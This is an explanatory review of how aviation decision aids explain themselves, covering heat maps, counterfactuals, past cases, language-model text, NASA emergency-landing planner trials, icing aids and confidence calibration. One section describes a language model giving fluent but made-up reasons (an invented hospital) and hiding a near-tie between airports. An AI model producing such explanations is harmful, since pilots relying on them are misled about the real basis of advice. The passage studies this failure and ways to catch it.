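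Suppose a network analyses a weather radar image and rates the route to C as risky. The pilot would see the same image with a glowing patch over one of the storms. This could expose a gross error, such as a patch over a mountain that the network had misclassified as rain. It would reveal much less about subtler errors, because the patch marks which area affected the rating, but not what the network detected there or whether it raised or lowered the risk. The first method may also leave a decisive storm unmarked, because when the network's confidence is already very high, making one dot brighter hardly changes its output.

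Colour is a particular difficulty in a cockpit because weather radar already uses red for heavy rain, and warnings are red too. A pilot could mistake a red patch that only means "this affected the result" for a worse storm. Researchers have tried heat maps with air traffic controllers, who also work mainly from a picture. The choice between B and C involves a table of figures, and a heat map of a table would just be feature attribution in colour.

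### Counterfactual search

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different recommendation. Formally, it looks for the altered case *x′* closest to the real case *x* for which the model recommends the other airport.

In the invented example, the planner ranks C ahead of B, 85.6% to 84.7%. If low cloud alone accounts for B's approach figure of 0.90, the cloud base under NASA's 2009 formula is 900 feet above the decision altitude. B would overtake C if its approach figure rose to about 0.91, which corresponds to a height of 910 feet. So the search could return this explanation: "The planner would recommend B if the cloud base there were ten feet higher."

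This is useful because it shows how close the two options are. Routine weather reports give the height of low cloud in steps of 100 feet, so a ten-foot difference is far too small for them to show. A pilot who knows this would see that the planner has no real preference between B and C, and could let the hospital decide. Someone in a hurry might wrongly conclude that B's cloud is ten feet too low to be safe. The sentence only gives the height at which the planner's ranking changes, which has no special significance for the aircraft.

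The search can also return many different answers. B would come out ahead if its runway figure rose from 0.97 to just over 0.98, if its en route figure did the same, or if the storms on the way to C worsened enough to lower C's en route figure from 0.90 to 0.89. These changes are all about one hundredth, so which one appears on the screen depends on how the programmer measured distance, and each one draws the pilot's attention to a different part of the flight. The designer can restrict the search to things that may change in time, but has to list them in advance.

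### Similar past cases

A program can look up earlier flights that resemble the current one instead of analysing the model. It describes each past diversion by a set of numbers, measures how far each set is from the current flight's, and shows the nearest few. For airport B, the pilot might read: "Of the ten most similar approaches, nine ended in a landing at the first attempt and one crew went around because of low cloud."

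This format suits tasks in which pilots have little experience, and a captain can judge a past case without knowing about algorithms. But "similar" covers only the factors in the database, and it depends on the scale chosen for each one. Quintero Guzman and colleagues used the same idea to label their new scenarios, after rescaling each factor to run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, the airports in a database leave an aircraft with two to four tonnes of fuel, so a difference of one tonne counts as 0.5. If someone adds a single case with twelve tonnes, that difference counts as only 0.1, and the program starts to present flights as similar even when any pilot would call them different in fuel.

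Records of past flights are also selective. Crews attempt an approach when they expect it to work, so nine landings in ten attempts may partly reflect the judgment of captains who turned away on worse days. The records don't show what would have happened at the airports those crews decided against. Because diversions are rare, even the most similar past flight may be very different from the current one. A display that lists the "most similar" flights without showing how similar they are would conceal this.

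Past cases faithfully explain a recommendation when the model made it by looking up those similar cases. If a neural network made the recommendation and a separate program found the cases afterwards, they may have had no influence on it.

### Text written by a language model

Templates are a much simpler way to produce sentences about a recommendation than a language model. A programmer writes a sentence with gaps for the phase of flight, the rating and the weak point, and the software fills them in. The statements of reasons on the NASA displays have this regular form. Templates can't produce made-up reasons, but they only cover situations the programmer foresaw.

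A *language model* writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on how likely it is to follow the text so far. An engineer could give it the planner's figures for the three airports, mention the sick passenger, and ask for two sentences on why C ranks first. A good answer would be: "C has a slightly higher chance of a first-attempt landing than B, 86% versus 85%. Its main risk is storms on the way." The pilot could also ask follow-up questions, which none of the other formats allows.

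A bad answer might read just as well: "C is the best choice because it combines a high chance of landing with good access to medical care." The planner has no data on medical care, and C has no hospital nearby. But the request mentioned a patient, and text that justifies an airport for a patient usually mentions a hospital. Likelihood drives the choice of words, and nothing in the process forces them to match the planner's calculation. An answer can also omit that B and C are practically tied, which is harder to notice than a false statement.

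Software can catch some of these errors by comparing every number in the text with the planner's table and rejecting any factor the planner doesn't use. This works because the planner records what it calculated. If the language model picked the airport itself, its reasons are generated text with no such record to check them against.

One can still test those reasons by changing the input. If the text cites a hospital, one can remove the hospital from the description and run the model again. If the recommendation and everything else stay the same, the hospital probably didn't decide it. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may reject an airport for both its short runway and its crosswind, and removing only one would leave the result unchanged even though both reasons were genuine. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single comparison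 is weak evidence.

In May, Airbus (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, that is meant to extend from aircraft design to "on-board capabilities". MD80.it's *Airbus stringe una partnership con Mistral AI per rafforzare l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) lists technical documents for aircraft and helicopters among the planned uses. For use on board, the companies are exploring automatic object recognition, which Airbus says could improve situation awareness. Because this is an image task, a heat map would be a more obvious explanation than a paragraph. According to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026), an Airbus specialist has since also named help for pilots as an early application. These plans are not evidence that pilots decide better with generated explanations.

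### How far the surveys cover tests on operators

Kong and colleagues compared 30 earlier surveys of explainable AI by topic. Only six dealt with people and autonomous systems working as a team, and only one, from 2024, covered explanations generated by language models. Their own survey puts pilots in a special class of users with high technical skill, who need in-depth information specific to their field. This may be true for a briefing before the flight, but it fits poorly with the interviewed pilot who, in the air, only checks whether the hydraulic pressure is in the green range.

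The 2022 survey by Degas and colleagues covered air traffic management and is now mainly of historical interest, but its classification of explanations is still useful. *Descriptive* explanations describe a model or its output, as Shapley values do. *Predictive* ones show how the model would respond to a change, as a counterfactual does for a single case. *Prescriptive* ones detect an error in the model and propose a way around it. For Hanover, a prescriptive explanation would have to detect that traffic was missing from the criteria, which is much harder than describing the score. Degas and colleagues concluded that validation by authorities and end users was a key issue still to be addressed.

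The literature had grown by 2026, when Yiu, Li and colleagues selected 175 studies from 1,794 search results for *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence*. They sorted 54 under accidents, 59 under the assessment of human performance, and 62 under systems for safer operations, such as advisories and virtual copilots. Language models accounted for 28% of the 46 publications from 2024. The review recommends explainable AI as future work.

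Gafuroğlu's narrower study, *Havacılıkta Açıklanabilir Yapay Zekâ (XAI) Araştırmalarının Entelektüel ve Sosyal Yapısı* (2026), maps the intellectual and social structure of explainable AI research in aviation. It analyses 331 documents statistically and eight papers on trust and certification in depth, and identifies accountability and human–machine interface design as gaps.

These totals don't show how many systems pilots or controllers have tried. To be included in the review by Yiu and colleagues, a study had to present an AI model and apply it to aviation safety or accident analysis, but it didn't have to show the model's output to anyone. Even a count of studies with pilots as participants would be misleading, because in much of the work on human performance the software assesses the pilot. For example, pilots may wear sensors so that a network can detect fatigue from their brain signals,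 but never see a recommendation.

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) is more helpful because it lists who evaluated each method and by what measure. It includes a 2023 study by Jmoona and colleagues in which nine air traffic controllers judged the acceptability and usability of LIME, SHAP and DALEX, another toolkit for explaining models. The European Commission also reports "impressive user acceptance" from a longer trial in a project called TAPAS, where controllers worked with explainable prototypes for a week. Neither result shows whether the controllers made better decisions.

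## Do pilots do better with probabilities or with reasons?

NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran two experiments, one with slides and one at a simulated ground station. In both, pilots trusted the planner most when they saw reasons as well as a success probability. At the ground station, the researchers also found that showing the probability changed what pilots did a good deal, while adding reasons made almost no further difference. Neither experiment shows that pilots chose better airports with either format.

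The idea of showing the risk came from the 2010 simulator experiment, in which several crews chose the long runway at Colorado Springs and crashed. Ho and colleagues suspected that those crews would have chosen differently if they had known how risky the option was. Dao (2015) also reported that pilots who tried the planner at an early ground station found it helpful when workload was high, but wanted better explanations of its recommendations.

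### Quicker decisions, but only in bad weather

The 2010 experiment tested whether the planner helps at all, regardless of the explanation. Five crews of airline pilots each spent two days in a full-motion simulator and faced 16 combinations of damage, weather, location and planning aid. The simplest aid listed nearby airports by runway length. A better one ranked them by risk, and the full planner also accounted for weather on the way and drew a route.

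In bad weather, crews generally decided faster with the full planner. In a few very difficult cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the simplest aid and four to five minutes with the planner. In mild weather, Meuleau and colleagues found no objective benefit, because a large airport with a long runway was usually close by and easy to find. The crews still preferred the planner in mild weather and felt it reduced their workload.

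So pilots can like a tool and feel that it helps in conditions where it makes no measurable difference. Most of the evidence favoring reasons over probabilities consists of similar ratings. The crews in 2010 also had to land at the airport they picked, unlike the pilots in the later experiments.

### Five airports on a slide

For the slide study, Ho and colleagues recruited 12 airline pilots, ten of them captains, each with more than 5,000 flight hours. Each pilot worked through six diversions around Denver. Two came with the facts alone, two with a success probability added, and two with both the probability and reasons. The pilots clicked through static slides with no time limit.

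In three of the scenarios, the pilot and the planner had the same relevant information. In one, a violent downdraught had closed Denver, and in another, a disabled aircraft was blocking the airport at Eagle. In the other three scenarios, the pilot had information that the planner lacked: a passenger was ill, a windshield had shattered, or the second of two air-conditioning units had failed and the cabin was losing pressure.

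After each pair of scenarios, the pilots rated seven statements about the Emergency Landing Planner (ELP), such as "I think using the ELP will lead to positive outcomes." The sum of the ratings, from 7 to 49, was the trust score. Trust was lowest with facts, higher with probability and highest with reasons (F(2, 22) = 4.92, p < 0.05). If the displays had no effect, differences this large would occur less than one time in twenty. However, when the researchers compared the displays in pairs, only facts and reasons differed reliably. The differences between facts and probability and between probability and reasons could be due to chance.

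Pilots shown only the facts couldn't see how the planner rated the airports, so trust may have been higher with the other displays partly because they gave pilots something to judge.

All 12 pilots preferred the display with reasons. One recalled that it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". Workload and confidence did not change significantly, and confidence was high throughout. Workload was lowest with the probability alone, and Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots may have relied on the number and looked less closely at everything else. The later ground-station experiment could test this, unlike the slide study.

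Pilots' ratings of the statement "The ELP was transparent" did not differ significantly between displays, which fits poorly with the idea that the displays worked by making the planner more transparent. Pilots who gave higher transparency ratings did report more trust (r = 0.48, p < 0.01), but that p-value only fits if the analysis treated the 36 ratings as independent, even though they came from 12 pilots who each gave three. The correlation may also exist because pilots who liked the planner overall rated it higher on both transparency and trust.

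### Agreeing with a rating that is on the screen

Ho and colleagues measured agreement with the planner in two ways. For the first, pilots rated the safety of each diversion from "excellent" to "unacceptable", ignoring hospitals and the reason for diverting. The researchers compared these ratings with the planner's using *kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

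Agreement rose across the three displays (F(2, 22) = 4.05, p < 0.05), and again only the facts and reasons displays differed reliably from each other. The rise may not mean that explanations improve judgment, because the displays with a probability also printed the planner's rating on the same five-word scale as the worksheet. A pilot could raise agreement by copying the word from the screen.

Pilots copied the planner surprisingly little, with average kappa below 0.4 even with reasons. They tended to find the diversions safer than the planner did, and often judged by their own skill, with remarks such as "Oh, I know I can fly this diversion no problem." They might have been overconfident, or the planner might have been too cautious. The experiment included no landings, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

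### When the pilot knew more than the planner

The second measure matters more. Pilots ranked the five diversions from best to worst using everything they knew, including the sick passenger or the broken windshield. The researchers then correlated each pilot's ranking with the planner's. For five airports, Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure, is:

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20

Here *d* is the difference between an airport's place in the pilot's ranking and its place in the planner's. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If a pilot moves the planner's last choice to the top because it is the only airport near a hospital, and leaves the others in order, the correlation is 0. A low correlation can therefore reflect good judgment when the planner lacks a decisive fact.

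| Average correlation with the planner's ranking | Facts | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the same information as the pilot | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked information the pilot had | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

In the top row, where following the planner was reasonable, agreement rose when the probability was shown, though the increase fell just short of significance (F(2, 22) = 2.99). The reasons did not raise it further. In the bottom row, where agreement should have stayed low, it stayed low with the probability but more than doubled with the reasons.

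Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been "too convincing" and led pilots to agree with a planner they should have overruled. If so, the display that all 12 pilots preferred made them worse at catching the planner's omissions.

The evidence for this is weak. The differences in the bottom row are not significant (F(2, 22) = 0.73). Each average covers 12 rankings, one per pilot, so two pilots who went from a correlation of −0.5 to 1 would account for nearly the whole gap between 0.16 and 0.42. Different pilots also saw different emergencies with each display. If the planner's order suited a broken windshield better than a sick passenger, the mix of scenarios could have produced the same pattern.

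Even a real increase in agreement with the planner wouldn't necessarily mean overreliance. Suppose the airport with the hospital has a dangerous crosswind, and the planner gives this as a reason for ranking it lower. A pilot who then moves that airport down the list has a good reason to agree with the planner, since the aircraft must land safely before the patient can reach the hospital. To distinguish this from blind agreement, we would need to know which airport was best in each scenario.

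Ho and colleagues had no such answer key. They pooled the 12 pilots' own rankings into what they call an expert ranking for each scenario, so comparing a pilot's ranking with it shows only how far that pilot agreed with the group.

| Average correlation with the pooled ranking of all 12 pilots | Facts | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the same information as the pilot | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
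| Planner lacked information the pilot had | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

In the scenarios where the planner lacked information, giving pilots reasons moved their rankings closer to the planner's and further from each other's. This would be expected if the reasons persuaded only some pilots. Ho and colleagues suggest instead that pilots may weigh a hospital or a maintenance base differently. That could well be true, but it doesn't explain why pilots disagreed most when they were given reasons. With so few rankings, neither account has much support, and the researchers ask for further studies. The possibility that reasons persuade some pilots to follow a planner that lacks information should be taken seriously, but this result doesn't establish it.

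### Six aircraft at once

Sadler and colleagues moved the comparison to a simulated ground station and put pilots under time pressure. Twelve airline pilots played a ground operator who finds new airports for aircraft in trouble, a job that doesn't exist yet. Each pilot worked through six scenarios, two with each display, with six aircraft to land in each scenario, for a total of 36 decisions per pilot and 432 overall.

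Each scenario had three low-risk aircraft, whose best option had a success probability of at least 80%, and three high-risk aircraft, whose best option had a success probability of 40% to 65%. The planner always recommended the runway that its risk model rated best, so none of the advice was deliberately bad.

The researchers logged whether pilots accepted a recommendation, whether they *checked* it by opening the recommended airport's weather report or approach chart, and whether they *explored* by asking the planner about another airport or opening that airport's weather report.

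When pilots saw only the recommendation, they checked 61% to 65% of the time. When they also saw a probability, with or without reasons, they checked 28% to 44% of the time, a significant drop (p = 0.015). The probability likely caused the drop, since pilots who saw it without reasons checked just as rarely. Reasons that already mention the weather might make opening a weather report seem unnecessary, but that can't explain the drop among pilots who saw no reasons.

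Exploring depended on the risk:

| Share of recommendations for which pilots explored other options | Bare recommendation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

This is the best evidence in favour of showing a probability. With the bare recommendation, pilots looked for alternatives equally often in easy and hard cases, so they apparently couldn't tell, or didn't work out, which aircraft were in trouble. With the probability, they stopped looking in half of the easy cases and kept looking in the hard ones. On average, they looked for alternatives for 3.4 of the six aircraft instead of 4.4. This is a sensible way to save effort for someone with six aircraft and little time, as long as the planner is right about which cases are easy.

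Sadler and colleagues noticed that pilots shown a 55% chance of success often accepted the figure without opening the weather report, but then looked for a better airport. They seem to have trusted the planner's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best option. One possible reason is that 55% sounds bad even when it is the best available, and the figure gives no information about other runways. A line such as "next best option: 48%" might have spared them the search, but nobody tried this.

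Adding reasons to the probability made almost no difference to checking or exploring. Every pilot who saw reasons also saw the probability, so this result doesn't show whether reasons alone affect behaviour. A pilot who has just read "55%" may already have decided to look elsewhere and have no use for a sentence about crosswind. Without the number, the same sentence might have had the same effect as the number did. Nor can the higher trust be attributed to reasons alone, since the display pilots trusted most showed both.

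### When checking less is a mistake

In their abstract, Sadler and colleagues describe higher trust, higher agreement and a reduced need to check as confirmation that transparency helps pilots rely on automated advice. Less checking did little harm in this experiment because every recommendation was the best by the planner's own standard. In actual use, the planner will sometimes work from an old weather report or leave out a relevant fact, and then checking is the pilot's main protection.

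Suppose the planner rates 100 flights as low-risk, but in five of them it has missed a hazard that the current weather report would reveal. If pilots checked as often as they did for low-risk aircraft in the experiment, they would open the weather report for about three of those five flights with the bare recommendation, and for only one or two with a probability or reasons.

The trouble is that a hazard the planner doesn't know about can't lower its figure. The flight appears among the easy cases, where pilots with a probability look least. The number directs attention well towards dangers that the planner has recognised and away from the ones it has missed. Reasons could in principle fix this, because a pilot may notice that a factor is absent from the list. But pilots with reasons checked low-risk aircraft about as rarely as pilots with the number alone. (How pilots respond to advice that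 is actually wrong needs its own experiments, since this one had none.)

### Did explanations make pilots agree more?

Sadler and colleagues found no significant effect of the display on whether pilots accepted a recommendation (p > 0.10). This result doesn't support their claim, made in the abstract and conclusion, that agreement with the planner rose with transparency.

Risk did have a significant effect on pilots' agreement with the recommendations (p = 0.046), but the paper describes that effect in opposite ways. According to the results section, agreement increased with risk. According to the discussion, pilots accepted fewer recommendations for high-risk aircraft (73% to 86%, depending on the display) than for low-risk aircraft (79% to 95%). The percentages match the discussion, so the sentence in the results section is probably a mistake.

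The paper also gives the number of pilots who accepted every recommendation they received in a given condition:

| Pilots (out of 12) who accepted all recommendations | Bare recommendation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| High-risk aircraft | 5 | 6 | 2 |

For high-risk aircraft, two pilots accepted every recommendation when they saw reasons, compared with six when they saw only the probability. Pilots accepted 79% of recommendations shown without an explanation for both kinds of aircraft, so the 73% and 86% acceptance rates for high-risk aircraft must come from the two displays with explanations. Given the pilot counts, the 73% most likely belongs to the display with reasons.

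If so, adding reasons to a poor probability made pilots reject more advice, the opposite of the claim in the abstract. The 13-percentage-point gap would be about nine of the 72 decisions behind each figure. Perhaps the reasons gave pilots something specific to object to, such as a crosswind they would rather avoid. Those pilots then sent aircraft to runways that were riskier by the planner's estimates, although they may have had other considerations. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers didn't test the difference, and a handful of pilots could have produced it.

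This result also seems to conflict with the slide study, which raised the worry that reasons made pilots agree too much. Both results could be true if pilots find reasons persuasive when they describe a safe airport and off-putting when they describe a dangerous one. The scenarios with missing information may have contained more descriptions of safe airports. But each experiment had 12 pilots, so it is hard to dismiss the possibility that both results are noise.

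### One experiment, two papers

The trust result from the ground station appears in two publications. *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the same experiment and the same statistic, F(2, 22) = 4.39, but with 13 pilots instead of 12. It also reports that two-thirds of the pilots were captains and 75% were at least somewhat familiar with the area, which is possible with 12 pilots but not 13. But one of its tests has the form F(5, 7), which fits 13 pilots divided among six display orders. Perhaps one pilot's background data and activity logs were missing. The discrepancy hardly matters for the result, but the two publications provide evidence from only one experiment.

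The paper by Lyons and colleagues is more useful for its finding that the order in which pilots saw the displays affected their trust (p < 0.05), which Sadler and colleagues don't mention. In particular, pilots trusted the bare recommendation less when they had already used a version with a probability or reasons.

This weakens the trust result. A pilot who has just lost a helpful feature will give the display without it a lower rating, but a pilot who had only ever used that display might not distrust it. Lyons and colleagues adjusted for order in the main analysis, and trust still differed between the displays. They don't report whether pilots trusted the display with reasons more than the one with only a probability, so the significant result could come entirely from the difference between reasons and the bare recommendation. Only two or three pilots saw the displays in each order, too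 few to estimate the size of the contrast effect. The slide study found no effect of order on trust.

### A table of factors and sliders

In NASA's next ground-station study, Brandt and colleagues added the table of factors described earlier to the explanation, with sliders for changing the weights. By then, words had replaced the planner's numeric output.

The participants were four airline dispatchers and only two pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each spent 50 minutes monitoring up to 30 aircraft with the new features and 50 minutes without them, finding new airports for about six aircraft in each session. Because the new features also included an electronic checklist, the study compared two whole workstations, and any difference between them can't be attributed to a particular feature.

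All six participants preferred the new version. On a nine-point scale, their confidence that they had chosen appropriate airports rose from 6.33 to 7.83 (p = 0.01). Their confidence in the planner's recommendations also rose, from 5.33 to 6.67, but with six people this was not significant (p = 0.17). Their willingness to follow the planner without hesitation was near the middle of the scale in both versions, at 5.17 and 5.67. One participant said that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision "without knowing why".

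In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues also timed each flight plan change made by the same six operators and used cameras to measure where the operators looked.

| Average per change of flight plan | Without new features | With new features | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 64 s | 101 s | 0.026 |
| Looking at the planner | 28 s | 54 s | 0.009 |
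| Looking at the map display | 21 s | 38 s | 0.10 |
| Looking at other displays | 16 s | 10 s | 0.06 |

Operators took 37 seconds longer with the new features. They spent part of this time moving the sliders, but operators who didn't move them still seem to have spent longer on the planner (42 seconds against 28, p = 0.08). They also looked less at the other displays, such as the flight instruments and airport charts. Strybel and colleagues had planned to treat time on those displays as a possible sign of checking. By that measure, the richer explanation may have reduced checking, as the probability did in the earlier experiment. But operators may also have needed the other displays less because the table already contained the facts.

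It is unknown whether the extra time was worthwhile. Strybel and colleagues ask on their slides whether it led to better solutions, but their measures can't show this. Spending half a minute to find a better airport is reasonable when a passenger has a mild complaint, but the delay matters when a fire is burning in the wheel well. The higher confidence doesn't show that the time was well spent either, since people can feel surer without choosing any better.

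When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six operators used the sliders to change the weight on distance, presumably because they wanted a closer airport than the planner's preset weights favoured. In the medical emergency, only one operator changed anything. The sliders let operators change the weights behind a recommendation and have the planner search again, whereas pilots in the earlier experiments could only reject a recommendation they disagreed with. This looks like a promising use of an explanation, but five operators adjusting one slider doesn't show that they chose a better airport.

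The study adds little to the comparison between probabilities and reasons, because its two accounts disagree about whether both versions of the display gave reasons. Brandt and colleagues report that short statements of reasons appeared on the map display in both versions, in which case the study tested the addition of a table of factors to those reasons. Strybel and colleagues report that the version without the new features had only the weather report, in which case the study tested reasons, the table and everything else together.

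Brandt and colleagues then moved some of the tools to a tablet for a simulated cockpit and planned to test them there with and without the new features. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have shown pilots the planner's reasons without an overall rating. There also seems to be none that repeats the slide study's scenarios with enough pilots to find out whether reasons draw them towards a planner that is missing a vital fact.

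## What happens when the advice is wrong, and does a confidence display help?

NASA's ground-station experiment included no bad advice, but two simulator experiments on in-flight icing used software that was sometimes wrong. In the first, pilots who received wrong advice did worse than pilots who received none. In the second, pilots who could see the software's confidence in its current judgment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

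### The chance of landing and the chance of being right

The probability of an outcome, such as landing on the first attempt, can be high while the system's confidence in its judgment is low, or the other way round.

A label such as "95% confident" could mean that a landing is likely or that the planner's assessment is reliable, even when that assessment is unfavourable. Suppose a planner gives an airport a 95% chance of a landing at the first attempt, but the weather report behind this figure is 50 minutes old and fog is forming in the region. Confidence in that estimate should be low. At a second airport, the tower measured a crosswind beyond the aircraft's limit on the only runway a minute ago. The chance of landing there may be 5%, and confidence in that estimate can be very high.

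A planner could include its doubt about the weather in the outcome probability, but the pilot would lose some information. For example, the old report might have an even chance of still being correct. The chance of landing is 95% if it is correct and 15% if the fog has arrived, so the combined chance is 55%. The pilot might see the same 55% for another airport, where the risk comes from gusts that the tower has measured well.

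Radioing for a new report is worthwhile only for the foggy airport. If the crew has an alternative with an 80% chance, calling the foggy airport improves its prospects to 87.5%, because half the time the crew will learn that the 95% option is open. Calling the gusty airport would leave the crew with the same 80% alternative.

### Wrong advice about ice

The icing software doesn't rate airports. It diagnoses a problem, so the relevant number is its confidence in the diagnosis.

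Ice on the wings can make them *stall*, meaning the airflow separates from the surface and much of the lift disappears. The pilot should then lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make the tailplane stall instead, and the nose drops. The usual response is then to pull back and retract the flaps. These responses are nearly opposite, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

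Pilots have few other ways to find out where the ice is. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, although they can't always see the tailplane. The researchers were developing software that would estimate the effect of ice from how the aircraft was flying.

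In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays for such software on 27 commercial pilots in three groups of nine. One group flew without any aid. The second had a *status display*, which showed where the ice was, and the third had a *command display*, which showed how to respond. Pilots could reject the command display's recommendations, unlike the orders of a collision avoidance system.

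Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice can cause. There was ice on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight, and none in four. The aid was right 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues give the following stall rates from the experiment, without separating the two displays:

| Information from the aid | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
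| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Accurate information reduced the stall rate by about two-fifths, and inaccurate information nearly tripled it. If these rates apply to all the approaches, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. The required accuracy may be even higher, because pilots would probably follow a more reliable aid more readily and so do worse when it was wrong.

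Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was most harmful with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. With a status display, the pilot still has to work out what to do, and may notice that the way the aircraft is shaking doesn't fit the reported tailplane ice. A pilot with a command display can skip that step. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly and had only nine pilots per group.

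With both displays, wrong information made pilots perform worse than the unaided group, so the status display wasn't safe either. "Ice on the tailplane" is the software's conclusion, although it looks like a fact, and the pilot can't easily check it.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable to commands in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, whose human-factors section Sarter helped to write, are more open to commands. They suggest that commands may suit urgent problems such as a stall, while status displays may suit cases where there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But a stall shortly before landing is both urgent and very dangerous, so this guidance supports either format. It favours status displays for most diversions, since the crew usually has some minutes to think.

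### Confidence that changes from case to case

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether a continually updated measure of confidence would help pilots use an aid that is sometimes wrong. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half had a display of the aid's current confidence, which according to a later description was a graph showing whether confidence was high, variable or low.

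Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals may account for part of the benefit, because a pilot who starts the wrong recovery can sometimes switch to the right one in time.

Both groups had the aid, so the experiment doesn't show that pilots did better with the aid and its confidence display than they would have alone. That comparison matters because the aid in the earlier study probably did more harm than good.

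Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that a common strategy among McGuirl and Sarter's pilots was to reject all advice the display marked as low-confidence, even though some of it was correct. Whether this strategy makes sense depends on how often low-confidence advice is wrong.

### What "80% confident" should mean

Software is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 judgments given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The table shows three hypothetical systems that each gave 100 judgments at that level.

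| Judgments that were right | Calibration | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | Overconfident | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 80 of 100 | Calibrated | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95 of 100 | Underconfident | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The *Brier score* is a common measure of how good such statements are:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (c − o)²

*N* is the number of judgments, *c* is the stated confidence, and *o* is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. At 80% confidence, every correct judgment adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and every wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. For the calibrated system, the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A system that always states 50% scores 0.25.

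The underconfident system has the best score because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. If a system gives all its judgments at confidence *c* and a share *p* of them are right, the score splits into two parts:

BS = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second part is the penalty for miscalibration, which is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 for the overconfident system. Engineers can remove this penalty by changing the displayed figure from 80% to 60%, but the system will still be wrong in 40 of 100 cases.

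A confidence display can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a pilot tell good advice from bad. For example, a system that is right 75% of the time and always displays "75%" is calibrated, but it shows the same number whether its advice is right or wrong.

### Calibrated labels that didn't help

Tatasciore and colleagues tested labels that did vary and were perfectly calibrated. They gave 131 students a task in which software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. The software was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these words meant 90% and 60%. Every 100 missions had the following breakdown:

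| Label | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 |

These labels have a Brier score of 0.165, a little better than the 0.1875 for a constant "75%".

Rejecting all low-confidence advice would reduce accuracy in this example. Someone who accepts every "highly confident" recommendation and rejects every "somewhat confident" one makes 65 correct choices (45 + 20), while someone who accepts everything makes 75. When there are only two options, advice with 60% confidence is still more likely to be right than the alternative. Low confidence is a reason to look for other evidence, but a pilot who finds none should usually follow the advice.

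The labels had no overall benefit. Students who saw them accepted 89% of the correct advice and rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students without labels. The labels changed how readily students agreed with the advice, but did not make them better at telling whether it was correct. When the label was "highly confident", students accepted more of the correct advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64% against 74%).

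This task left little room for improvement. In practice rounds without the software, students in the label group had picked the right vehicle 82% of the time. If they had matched that accuracy when the advice was "somewhat confident" and accepted all the "highly confident" advice, they would have scored about 86%, and their actual score works out at about 85%.

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had more to gain from a confidence display than the students did. They had less chance to check the diagnosis themselves, and they could change their response as the aircraft reacted, whereas the students made one choice per mission. These differences might explain why the display helped the pilots but not the students. They don't show that it would help a crew choosing an airport, who, like the students, can often check the facts.

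Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a fuller explanation, which bears on the idea that pilots can spot what a planner has left out. Each student did half the missions with a display of how the software had calculated its scores. If the software had overlooked a factor, such as rain on a vehicle's path, the symbol for that factor was missing from the graph. With this display, students accepted more of the correct advice (91%, against about 86% without it) but rejected almost the same share of the wrong advice (73% against 72%).

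Showing the omission didn't help students catch more errors, even when they had up to 25 seconds per mission. Experienced pilots might notice missing traffic at Hanover more easily because they know what to expect there, but no one has tested this.

### Why calibration fails when it matters most

To check calibration, engineers need many cases in which they know the right answer. If software gives 100 judgments at 80% confidence and 80 are right, its true accuracy probably lies between 71% and 87%. If it gives only ten and eight are right, the range is 44% to 97%. Ten records of landings with a damaged rudder are therefore too few for an engineer to distinguish a well-calibrated system from one that is wrong almost half the time.

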